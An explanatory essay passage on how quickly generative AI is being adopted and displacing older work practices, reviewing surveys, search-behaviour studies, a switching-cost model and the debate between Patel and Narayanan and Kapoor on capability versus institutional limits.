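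The Census figure of about 25% is the best available estimate of the share of American firms that use AI. The 78% is closer to the share of workers who could use AI at work if they wanted to, and Allen suggests treating it as an upper limit on access. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work involves AI. Bonney and colleagues found that more than half of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

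Other rich countries show a similar spread. The OECD reports that 20.2% of firms in the countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. The share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. More than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, as did 87.9% of firms in Sweden's information and communication industry. The share of firms using AI in that industry can't rise much further, but those firms could still use it for more of their work.

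### Did AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

The main evidence that generative AI spread quickly comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), who found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. They compared its adoption with that of the PC and the internet, counting from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product. Generative AI had spread faster than either overall, but only as fast as the PC at work.

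The rule sensibly starts the count when ordinary people could first get the product, but choosing that date takes judgement. IBM launched its PC in 1981, four years after the Apple II, and developers could build on OpenAI's GPT-3 two years before ChatGPT came out. Counting from the Apple II would make PC adoption look slower, and counting from GPT-3 would reduce AI's lead.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that people adopting PCs had to buy a machine. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981 without a screen or a disk drive. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that most people already owned, over internet connections they already paid for. Those devices and connections took decades to spread, and the comparison doesn't include that time in AI's adoption.

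Comparing home and work gives a rough test of how much existing equipment matters. Households had to buy their own PCs, while office workers used ones their employers had paid for, so if existing equipment explains AI's lead, the lead should be larger at home than at work. AI has no lead at work, so existing equipment probably explains much of the overall lead, although there is no good estimate of how much. But employers had to pay for PCs too, so we might expect AI to have spread somewhat faster even at work. Obstacles inside organisations may have cancelled out that advantage.

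A fairer comparison would be with other free services that ran on equipment people already had, such as web search and social networks. It would also count hours of use, because a typist who got a PC in 1984 might have used it all day, whereas AI helps with only a small part of most users' work.

The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose steadily from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve, that pace implies it would take about fifteen years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if the ceiling is 100% of employed adults, or about ten years if it is 60%. Both estimates are for using AI at all, and the work itself may shift to AI more slowly.

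### Tasks that AI has taken over

In March 2026, Epoch AI asked employed people who had used AI in the past week, and used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, whether it had changed the tasks they do. Of these, 27% said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new tasks because of it. If workers use AI about as much as other adults, that 27% is only about 7% of all workers. The 7% is probably too low, because people who use AI mostly for personal tasks but sometimes for work weren't asked.

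In July, Epoch AI asked workers whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten common tasks. Data analysis was the most common answer, at 7.1% of workers, followed by reading documents at 5.7% and keeping records at 5.3%.

This is displacement in the strict sense, because workers now ask AI where they used to ask a person. But the one-in-five figure is a share of workers, so it doesn't show what share of tasks or contractors AI has displaced. If a team of eight stops sending its charts to a freelance analyst, all eight can truthfully answer yes, although only one person has lost the work. The survey also doesn't measure how much work moved, so replacing a monthly chart counts as much as replacing a full-time job.

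Workers who use AI for a task seldom hand over all of it. In the same survey, Epoch AI found that 57% of people who design software or computer systems used AI for it, but AI did all or nearly all of the task for only 10%. For each of the other nine tasks, that share was below 7%. Workers reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% of those where it did part. A person who shares a task with AI can have nearly as much to do as before, especially if she has to check the result.

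### Using AI instead of hiring someone

Firms can replace people with AI most easily when they buy work by the piece. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises research on online freelance markets, which found that demand for skills AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%. Demand held steady or rose for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots. A general slump in freelancing would probably have reduced demand for both kinds of skill, so AI is a plausible cause of the difference.

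The job postings can't show what the firms did instead. A firm that stops advertising for translators may be using AI, or may have hired a translator permanently. *Payrolls to Prompts* therefore uses Ramp's payment records, which show each firm's spending on both freelancers and AI.

Unlike in freelance markets, most firms report that AI has not changed their total employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

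AI can displace work without reducing employment at the firms that use it. A firm that drops a freelance translator hasn't cut a job, because the translator was never on its payroll. A firm whose staff each hand over a twentieth of their work to AI may keep everyone and get more done. Total employment is therefore a poor measure of early displacement. Most firms that use AI have replaced very little with it so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of users rely on it only to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that, among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

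Job cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and had invested in changing how they operate. Among firms similar in these respects, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no clear link with cuts. This fits what happened with factory electrification, where the large effects came from reorganising the work. These are correlations, however, and a firm already cutting staff may turn to AI to cope.

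### Whether chatbots reduce searching

The evidence is better for web search than for most other habits, because browsing records show what the same household did before and after it started using a chatbot. In April 2026, 60% of American adult citizens said they had used AI to look up an answer, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), but that shows only that they have tried it.

Shi and colleagues found that searches rose in the first few weeks after people took up chatbots, but were down 39% after five months or more. This helps to reconcile the two earlier main log studies, which seem to disagree. Padilla and colleagues found that searches fell by about 20% in households that took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), while Gholami and colleagues found a short-lived rise. Researchers who followed people for only a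 month could easily conclude that chatbots add to searching.

Searches may have fallen further in the later study partly because chatbots had improved. At first ChatGPT couldn't search the web, so it was little help with a shop's opening hours or yesterday's news. Shi and colleagues found that households which took up ChatGPT after February 2025, when anyone could use its web search without an account, cut back on conventional searching sooner than earlier adopters did. This evidence is only suggestive, because late adopters may differ from early ones.

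Even if people who adopt ChatGPT search much less, Google's total searches may fall only slightly. In the Shi data, ChatGPT never reached more than 7.9% of households in a month, compared with about 49% for Google. That is at most about 16 ChatGPT households for every 100 that searched on Google. If all 16 were among those 100, searched as much as the other 84 before adopting ChatGPT, and then cut their searches by 39%, total searches would fall by about 6%. The real effect was probably smaller, since many of them used ChatGPT only occasionally. Other sources of search growth could easily offset the fall, which may be why Google can report rising queries while regular chatbot users search less. These figures cover desktop computers and end in July 2025, and ChatGPT has grown a great deal since.

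OpenAI's claim to have reached a fifth of Google's search volume may also understate how many questions have moved from Google to ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues note that the figure counts only requests that make ChatGPT search the web. If someone asks what a word means and ChatGPT answers from its training, the question isn't counted, even though that person might once have typed it into Google.

When a question moves to a chatbot, websites tend to lose a visitor. Shi and colleagues found that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. Over ten months, the researchers could not trace a single click on a ChatGPT link for 74.4% of the households that used it. Some of the difference between Google and ChatGPT arises because people also use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting letters, which never involved visiting a website.

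### AI inside the old search box

People who don't use chatbots may still read the AI summaries above their search results. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, more than the 49% who used chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one.

People still type their questions into Google, but the habit of opening a result seems to be weakening. The best evidence is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They found that Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks from ordinary search results to outside websites by 38%. Because this was an experiment, the result isn't skewed by Google's tendency to show the summaries for questions that take a lot of browsing anyway. In a separate study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that the summaries cut visits to Wikipedia by about 15%.

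Browsing records support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely clicked on the sources in an AI Overview and were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing one, possibly because they had found what they wanted. But the study counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so a brief look at an email could also end a session. Even on pages without a summary, people clicked on a result only 15% of the time.

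The 38% fall in clicks is about the same size as the 39% fall in searching among households that took up ChatGPT, but the two involve different habits and different people. A household's searching falls only after it has used ChatGPT for months, while a summary can replace a click the first time someone sees one.

### People and firms that stop

Adoption figures can hide how many people stop using AI. If the share of workers using it rises from 40% to 45% in a year, 5% of workers may have started and none stopped, or 15% may have started and 10% stopped. To tell the difference, researchers have to survey the same people again, but most surveys of AI use report only the share using it at each date. There is no good estimate of how many people have tried AI and then stopped. The Census Bureau surveys the same firms every twelve weeks, so its records could show how many firms stop, but its headline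 figures don't include this number.

Nearly 90% of people who say they use generative AI use it every week, which suggests that regular use is common among those who stay. It is hard to tell from this indirect evidence how many people stop, because someone who gave up last year would probably no longer call herself a user.

Surveys differ on whether use of AI at work is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one by Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall, while those by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show continued growth towards 50%. A single fall may not mean much. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share of workers using generative AI dropped from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then rose every quarter to reach 45.2% in spring 2026. With roughly 3,500 workers in each survey, a drop of that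 size is near the limit of what chance would produce.

In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Some took this as a sign that companies were losing interest. Willison updated the chart a year later. The wording of the survey question changed in November 2025, so the old and new figures can't be compared directly. Under the new wording, the share rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October, so any pullback in 2025 didn't last.

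Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what AI they expected their firms to be using in three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms in most of those countries expected to use less generative AI but more of every other kind. Some may be planning to drop chatbots that disappointed them. Others may expect to replace a general chatbot with specialised software that they wouldn't count as generative AI, even if it runs on a language model.

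## Does cheap and easy AI imply fast displacement?

About six in ten American adults use generative AI, but it helps with only about one working hour in sixteen. People who expect AI to displace old habits within a few years and people who expect it to take decades can both accept these figures, but they disagree about why AI helps with so few working hours, and therefore about what would increase that share.

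### What a lower price can do

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the answer. As with the bookkeeper, a tool saves each person time worth $520 a year and costs $240 a year. Switching costs are spread evenly across the population from $0 to $2,000, and people switch if their net gain over two years exceeds their switching cost. That gain is $560, so 28% of people switch. The table varies these assumptions one at a time.

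| Change | Gain over two years | Range of switching costs | Share who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $560 | $0 to $2,000 | 28% |
| The tool becomes free | $1,040 | $0 to $2,000 | 52% |
| Switching costs halve, fee stays | $560 | $0 to $1,000 | 56% |
| Time saved doubles, fee stays | $1,600 | $0 to $2,000 | 80% |

No price cut can do more than make the tool free, and that adds less than halving the switching costs.

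The same percentage price cut also matters less once the price is low, because it saves people fewer dollars. Cutting the fee by 90%, from $240 to $24, saves each user $216 a year and raises the share by about 22 percentage points. Another 90% cut, to $2.40, saves less than $22 and adds about two points. Cutting the fee from $24 to nothing adds only slightly more. If AI prices fell by the same percentage every year, each year's fall would persuade fewer people to switch than the last.

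Prices might also rise. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that competition among AI systems may make computing power ten times as expensive in the coming years. In the example, a rise from $24 to $240 would cut the share from about 50% to 28%. But if the cost of summarising a lease rose from one cent to ten, hardly any property manager would go back to doing it by hand.

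The result in this example depends on how much the tool saves. If it saved time worth only $260 a year, 2% of people would pay $240 for it and 26% would switch if it were free. A price cut therefore increases adoption most for uses that save people little.

The example also gives the share of people who would switch, but not how long they would take. To get a speed from it, something has to change from year to year. With the fee at $24 and time worth $30 an hour, 10% of people switch when the tool saves about 5 minutes a week, and 90% switch when it saves about 36. For the share to rise from 10% to 90% in ten years, the time saved has to grow by 22% a year, or by 49% a year for the same rise in five.

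Other omissions make the example too optimistic. It assumes that everyone notices the tool. If a third of people never reconsidered what they do, which is roughly the share Allcott and colleagues estimated for search engines, the free tool would reach about 35% of the population instead of 52%. The example also assumes that nobody needs an employer's permission, and it counts people who start using the tool even if they still do the work the old way.

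### AI needs no new device

Unlike early PCs, chatbots run on devices people already own and take instructions in ordinary language, so users have no commands to learn. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), objects to the comparison with Instagram and Netflix because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription. Use of ChatGPT in its first two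 months mostly reflected curiosity, and a year later it had only about 200 million users.

That slowdown didn't last, and by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, that "deployment is not diffusion", doesn't depend on the number of users. A company can give everyone a new ability overnight, but people still have to find out what it is good for. Many people learned to use the early internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to get cheaper, whereas with AI they get access first and learn afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that removing the wait for equipment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

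In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) describes how that learning usually happens. A few early users show others what is possible, the others try it, and most people wait until the usefulness is obvious. If Vinsel is right, free access lets people try AI sooner but doesn't shorten the wait for its usefulness to become obvious. Free access matters most for tasks where people can judge the result after one attempt, such as turning a photograph of a recipe into a shopping list.

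### AI that does part of the switching

A language model can help with its own installation more than any earlier technology could. It can teach people to use it, which a tractor couldn't do, and it can also convert old files and rewrite the software that keeps a firm tied to an old system.

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that banks, airlines and governments still rely on. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) says replacing these systems stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. The people who wrote the code have retired, so firms have had to hire consultants to work out what it does. According to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*, the job now takes quarters instead of years with AI.

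Anthropic was selling the tool, while IBM had the opposite interest because it makes most of the mainframes that run COBOL. IBM replied that moving the code doesn't reproduce decades of work on fitting hardware and software together. ITPro reports that IBM's shares fell by 13.2% after Anthropic's announcement, their largest drop in more than 25 years. The fall shows what investors feared, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a bank can move its accounts.

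*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) measured part of the work of replacing old software. An engineer had Anthropic's Claude Code migrate 12 features of a company's business software to a modern language. Each feature took 4 minutes 54 seconds on average, so all 12 took about an hour of the agent's time. That hour doesn't include deciding which features to move or putting the new system into use.

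A year-long study at Google, summarised in *SDAD* (2026), covered more of the process. Three developers completed 39 migrations with 595 code changes, about three-quarters of which the model wrote. Participants reported that a migration took about half as much effort as before. People still chose the priorities and judged whether each change was safe to merge. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may save more effort.

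In the invented population, halving switching costs did slightly more than making the tool free, so Google's result is a serious reason to expect fast displacement. But Google has excellent programmers, good records and a way of testing each change. A firm with an old, heavily customized system, like those Bresnahan and Greenstein studied, would still have to find out which of the system's rules it needs.

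### Updates and defaults

A company can also add AI to a product people already use, so that they don't have to decide to use it. For example, OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, in 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Then GPT-5 began picking the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply.

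This case can support either side. For a year, hundreds of millions of people didn't use a better product that was one menu away, which is consistent with slow diffusion. OpenAI then changed what they were using in a single release, which is consistent with fast displacement.

The user still typed the same kind of question, though, and got a better answer. Updates take effect quickly when people can keep their routines, which is also why Google's summaries have reduced clicks on search results. They do much less to change practices outside the software, such as the partner's Friday review of leases.

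Employers' defaults also favour the old way. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that offices rely on the keyboard mainly because they designed email, forms and records around typed text. Hua expects AI that understands speech to end this, and says the error rate for speech recognition is already below 3%. Even so, typing stops being the standard between 2035 and 2045 in Hua's central scenario, and between 2028 and 2035 in the most optimistic one.

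### New firms in place of old ones

Old practices may disappear even if old firms don't change. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that even if AI improved itself rapidly, institutions would not adopt it any faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) raises another possibility, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which competitors replace the firms that don't adapt. A new lettings agency has no Friday review to abolish, so it can design its work around AI from the start, like the growing manufacturer who needed a new factory anyway and could design it around electric motors.

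In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) accept that AI makes it easier to start a business. They also describe investors who buy dental or accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, though they think it is too early to tell whether this will work.

Replacement takes time even when the new firms are clearly better. Suppose they have 2% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to the older firms' sales rises by 40% a year. They would need nearly twelve years to reach half the market, or a little under six if the ratio doubled every year.

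The growth of AI-based newcomers depends on whether customers will leave older firms. A translation agency's clients can send the next document to somebody else, but a company that has used the same accountant for twenty years may not want to explain its affairs to a stranger. Newcomers can avoid an older firm's routines, but not the rules and technical weaknesses that affect every firm. A new clinic needs the same licences as an old one, and a new law firm is just as liable for a mistake. There is little evidence so far on how much business AI-based newcomers have taken.

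### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks adoption is slow because the models can't yet do the work, and dismisses the explanation that firms need time to adopt AI as "cope".

Patel compares adopting AI to hiring. Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. An AI system as capable as a skilled person would be much easier to take on, because it could read the company's messages and files in minutes, and once a firm had found one copy that worked well, every other copy would be equally good. Patel argues that firms would rush to use such a system, and since they haven't done so outside programming, it must not exist yet. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can fit into an economy immediately if economies take so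 long to absorb anything new.

On this account, the models lack the ability to learn on the job. Patel tells of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the model would have to learn how her lab prepares its slides, and then someone would have to train it again for the next small task. A human assistant learns hundreds of such things from a few remarks.

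The comparison with immigrants works well for jobs that don't require a licence, but less well for medicine. However skilled a surgeon is, she usually can't operate in a new country until it licenses her.

Patel's other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimates that AI companies' revenue is about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if their models could do the same work. This is a weak test, because competition can keep the price of AI far below the wage it replaces. The lease summary cost 23 cents and would have taken the manager $60 worth of time. If AI did $30 trillion worth of work at that ratio, AI companies would collect about $115 billion. Patel now expects demand to drive up the price of computing, which would bring revenue closer to wages.

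Missing capability can't be the whole explanation either, because AI use varies widely among people who do the same tasks and can buy the same tools. But Patel is probably right about whole jobs, since none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees.

In the 2025 essay, Patel expects AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do, and doesn't predict that displacement is about to speed up. Patel argues that the pace will follow capability, and could be very fast once AI can learn that well. In the invented population, an assistant that taught itself the user's job would save more time and take less effort to adopt. If the time saved doubled and switching costs halved, everybody in it would switch.

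### How fast institutions can change

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow change even if AI were cheap and easy to use. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of an AI method from the development of a product, an individual's decision to use it, and its spread through society. Each step has its own limit on speed, and a laboratory breakthrough removes only the first limit. They therefore think the economic effects would remain gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

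Self-driving cars are their main example of what slows the step from invention to product. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but developers can't let them learn by crashing on public roads, and development took more than two decades. Office work has a milder version of this problem. Much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

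This is close to Patel's point about the biologist's slides. Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor all think that local, unwritten knowledge is a large obstacle. Patel expects a model that learns better to remove it, but Narayanan and Kapoor think more of the difficulty lies outside the model, in the cost of experiments, privacy rules and people's reluctance to hand over data, which better learning would not change.

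Their figures for actual use are out of date. They cited an estimate that generative AI was involved in 0.5 to 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024. A comparable estimate for spring 2026 is 6.3%, which is 80% above the top of the earlier range. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, complains that they understate AI's impact while denying that they do so. This increase gives the complaint some support, though 6.3% is still a small share of working hours.

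Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Even then, he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work.

### Safety rules and liability

Institutions have been slowest to change where a mistake can ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 cases in which software predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics,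 so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Regulators enforce some of this caution. Medical devices in America need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Courts can add to it by holding companies to their chatbots' promises. In 2024 Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

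But most of the work in a dangerous profession is not dangerous. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, a majority of doctors used AI, for example to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Safety rules may therefore preserve the role of doctors' judgement for a long time while doing little to protect their typists' jobs. Liability could also come to favour AI. If a model reliably caught cancers that radiologists missed, a hospital might be sued for not using it.

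### Checking as a limit

For unregulated work, Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their case on responsibility for the result. They describe software development as a sandwich, with writing the code in the middle, between deciding what to build and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has compressed the coding step. They report that the study that found 30% more software releases also found an eightfold rise in lines of code.

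If coding really became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases would mean coding had been about 26% of the work. Making coding instantaneous would then raise the increase only to 36%. These figures are rough because the number of lines is a poor measure of speed, but they support their view that even a perfect coding model would change less than people expect as long as humans do the rest.

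In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan himself expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely, leaving them to find out what needs doing. Humans may not keep that work either. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't do it too, including managing other AI systems, and says the whole dispute depends on whether it can.

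Displacement doesn't depend only on how cheap and easy AI is, because AI can be capable of a task without being allowed to take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable, just as they have crane operators although they could have built autonomous cranes. This is partly a recommendation, and firms under pressure may not follow it. In their 2025 essay, they concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because the person ends up approving everything or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops.

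Checking a sample of the AI's work takes far less human time than checking all of it. A firm that checks one sorted email in a thousand can double the number it sorts without hiring many more checkers. The need for checking therefore slows displacement substantially only where a single mistake is expensive and hard to spot, as in a lease, and where checking a sample isn't good enough.

Fear of blame slows adoption more when the blame falls on the wrong person. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, reports that Narayanan uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who is punished when an automated system she can't control goes wrong. An employee who expects this has a good reason to write the report herself rather than use AI. Fortune (2025) likewise argues that new technologies stall when institutions leave individuals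 or isolated teams to bear the uncertainty and liability. A firm can fix this without better AI by saying in advance who is responsible.

### When people want to deal with a person

Some people would refuse AI even if it were free and just as good. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment, describing doctor and computer as about equally accurate. The share who signed up was 40% when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would.

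A second experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), measured real purchases. Xueming Luo and colleagues had either chatbots or employees make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%.

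Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have softened since. They also concern people served by someone else's AI, rather than people using AI themselves. A student who wouldn't sign up to be diagnosed by a computer might well describe her symptoms to a chatbot when no doctor is available and nobody else will know.

Surveys are a less reliable guide. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* cites polls from the late 2010s in which over 70% of American drivers said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and three in five adults said they would be uncomfortable with a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. Few of them had probably tried either. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and a willing minority was enough to fill the cars.

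In other cases, the people who object don't get to choose. In the same polls, 76% said they wouldn't want to apply for a job if an algorithm selected the candidates, but applicants seldom decide how an employer reads their applications. A preference for people slows displacement most where customers can tell the difference and go elsewhere. The payments company Klarna may have run into this preference in May 2025, when it slowed its AI-driven job cuts and called for real people, according to a Bloomberg headline on EFF's list. The headline doesn't show whether customers disliked the chatbots or the chatbots did the job badly.

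### What would settle the dispute

The two explanations predict different things once capability is held fixed.

| What to observe | If capability is the obstacle | If people and institutions are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI has done well for several years | The old way has nearly gone | Many people still do them the old way |
| The first AI that learns a job as well as a new employee | Ordinary firms take it on within a year or two | Firms test it for years and go on hiring people |
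| Equally capable AI in licensed and unlicensed work | Similar speed in both | Licensed work lags by many years |
| New and old firms with the same tools | Little difference between them | New firms move much faster |
| Time spent checking as errors become rarer | Falls with the errors | Stays high until rules or responsibilities change |

Only the first row has much evidence so far, and it favours Narayanan and Kapoor. For nearly every work task, fewer than half of the workers who do it use AI, even when AI has handled the task well since 2023, as with drafting text. Patel could answer that drafting a letter depends on a client's history, which the model doesn't have. A fair test would use tasks that don't need that background, such as translating a standard form, and would follow the same workers for several years.

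The second row would be the most informative, but it requires a model that doesn't exist yet. Until then, a rapid rise in AI use after a better model comes out could fit Patel's account, or it could mean that people had only then learned to use the previous model. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether use rose just as much among people who kept the old model, which would mean that learning was the cause.

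Layoff counts are poor evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor report that more than 160 companies filed notices of mass layoffs in New York in the first full year after the state added a box for AI as a cause, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms that need fewer people tend to hire less rather than lay off staff, so an old way of working can shrink for years before the decline shows up in layoff notices.
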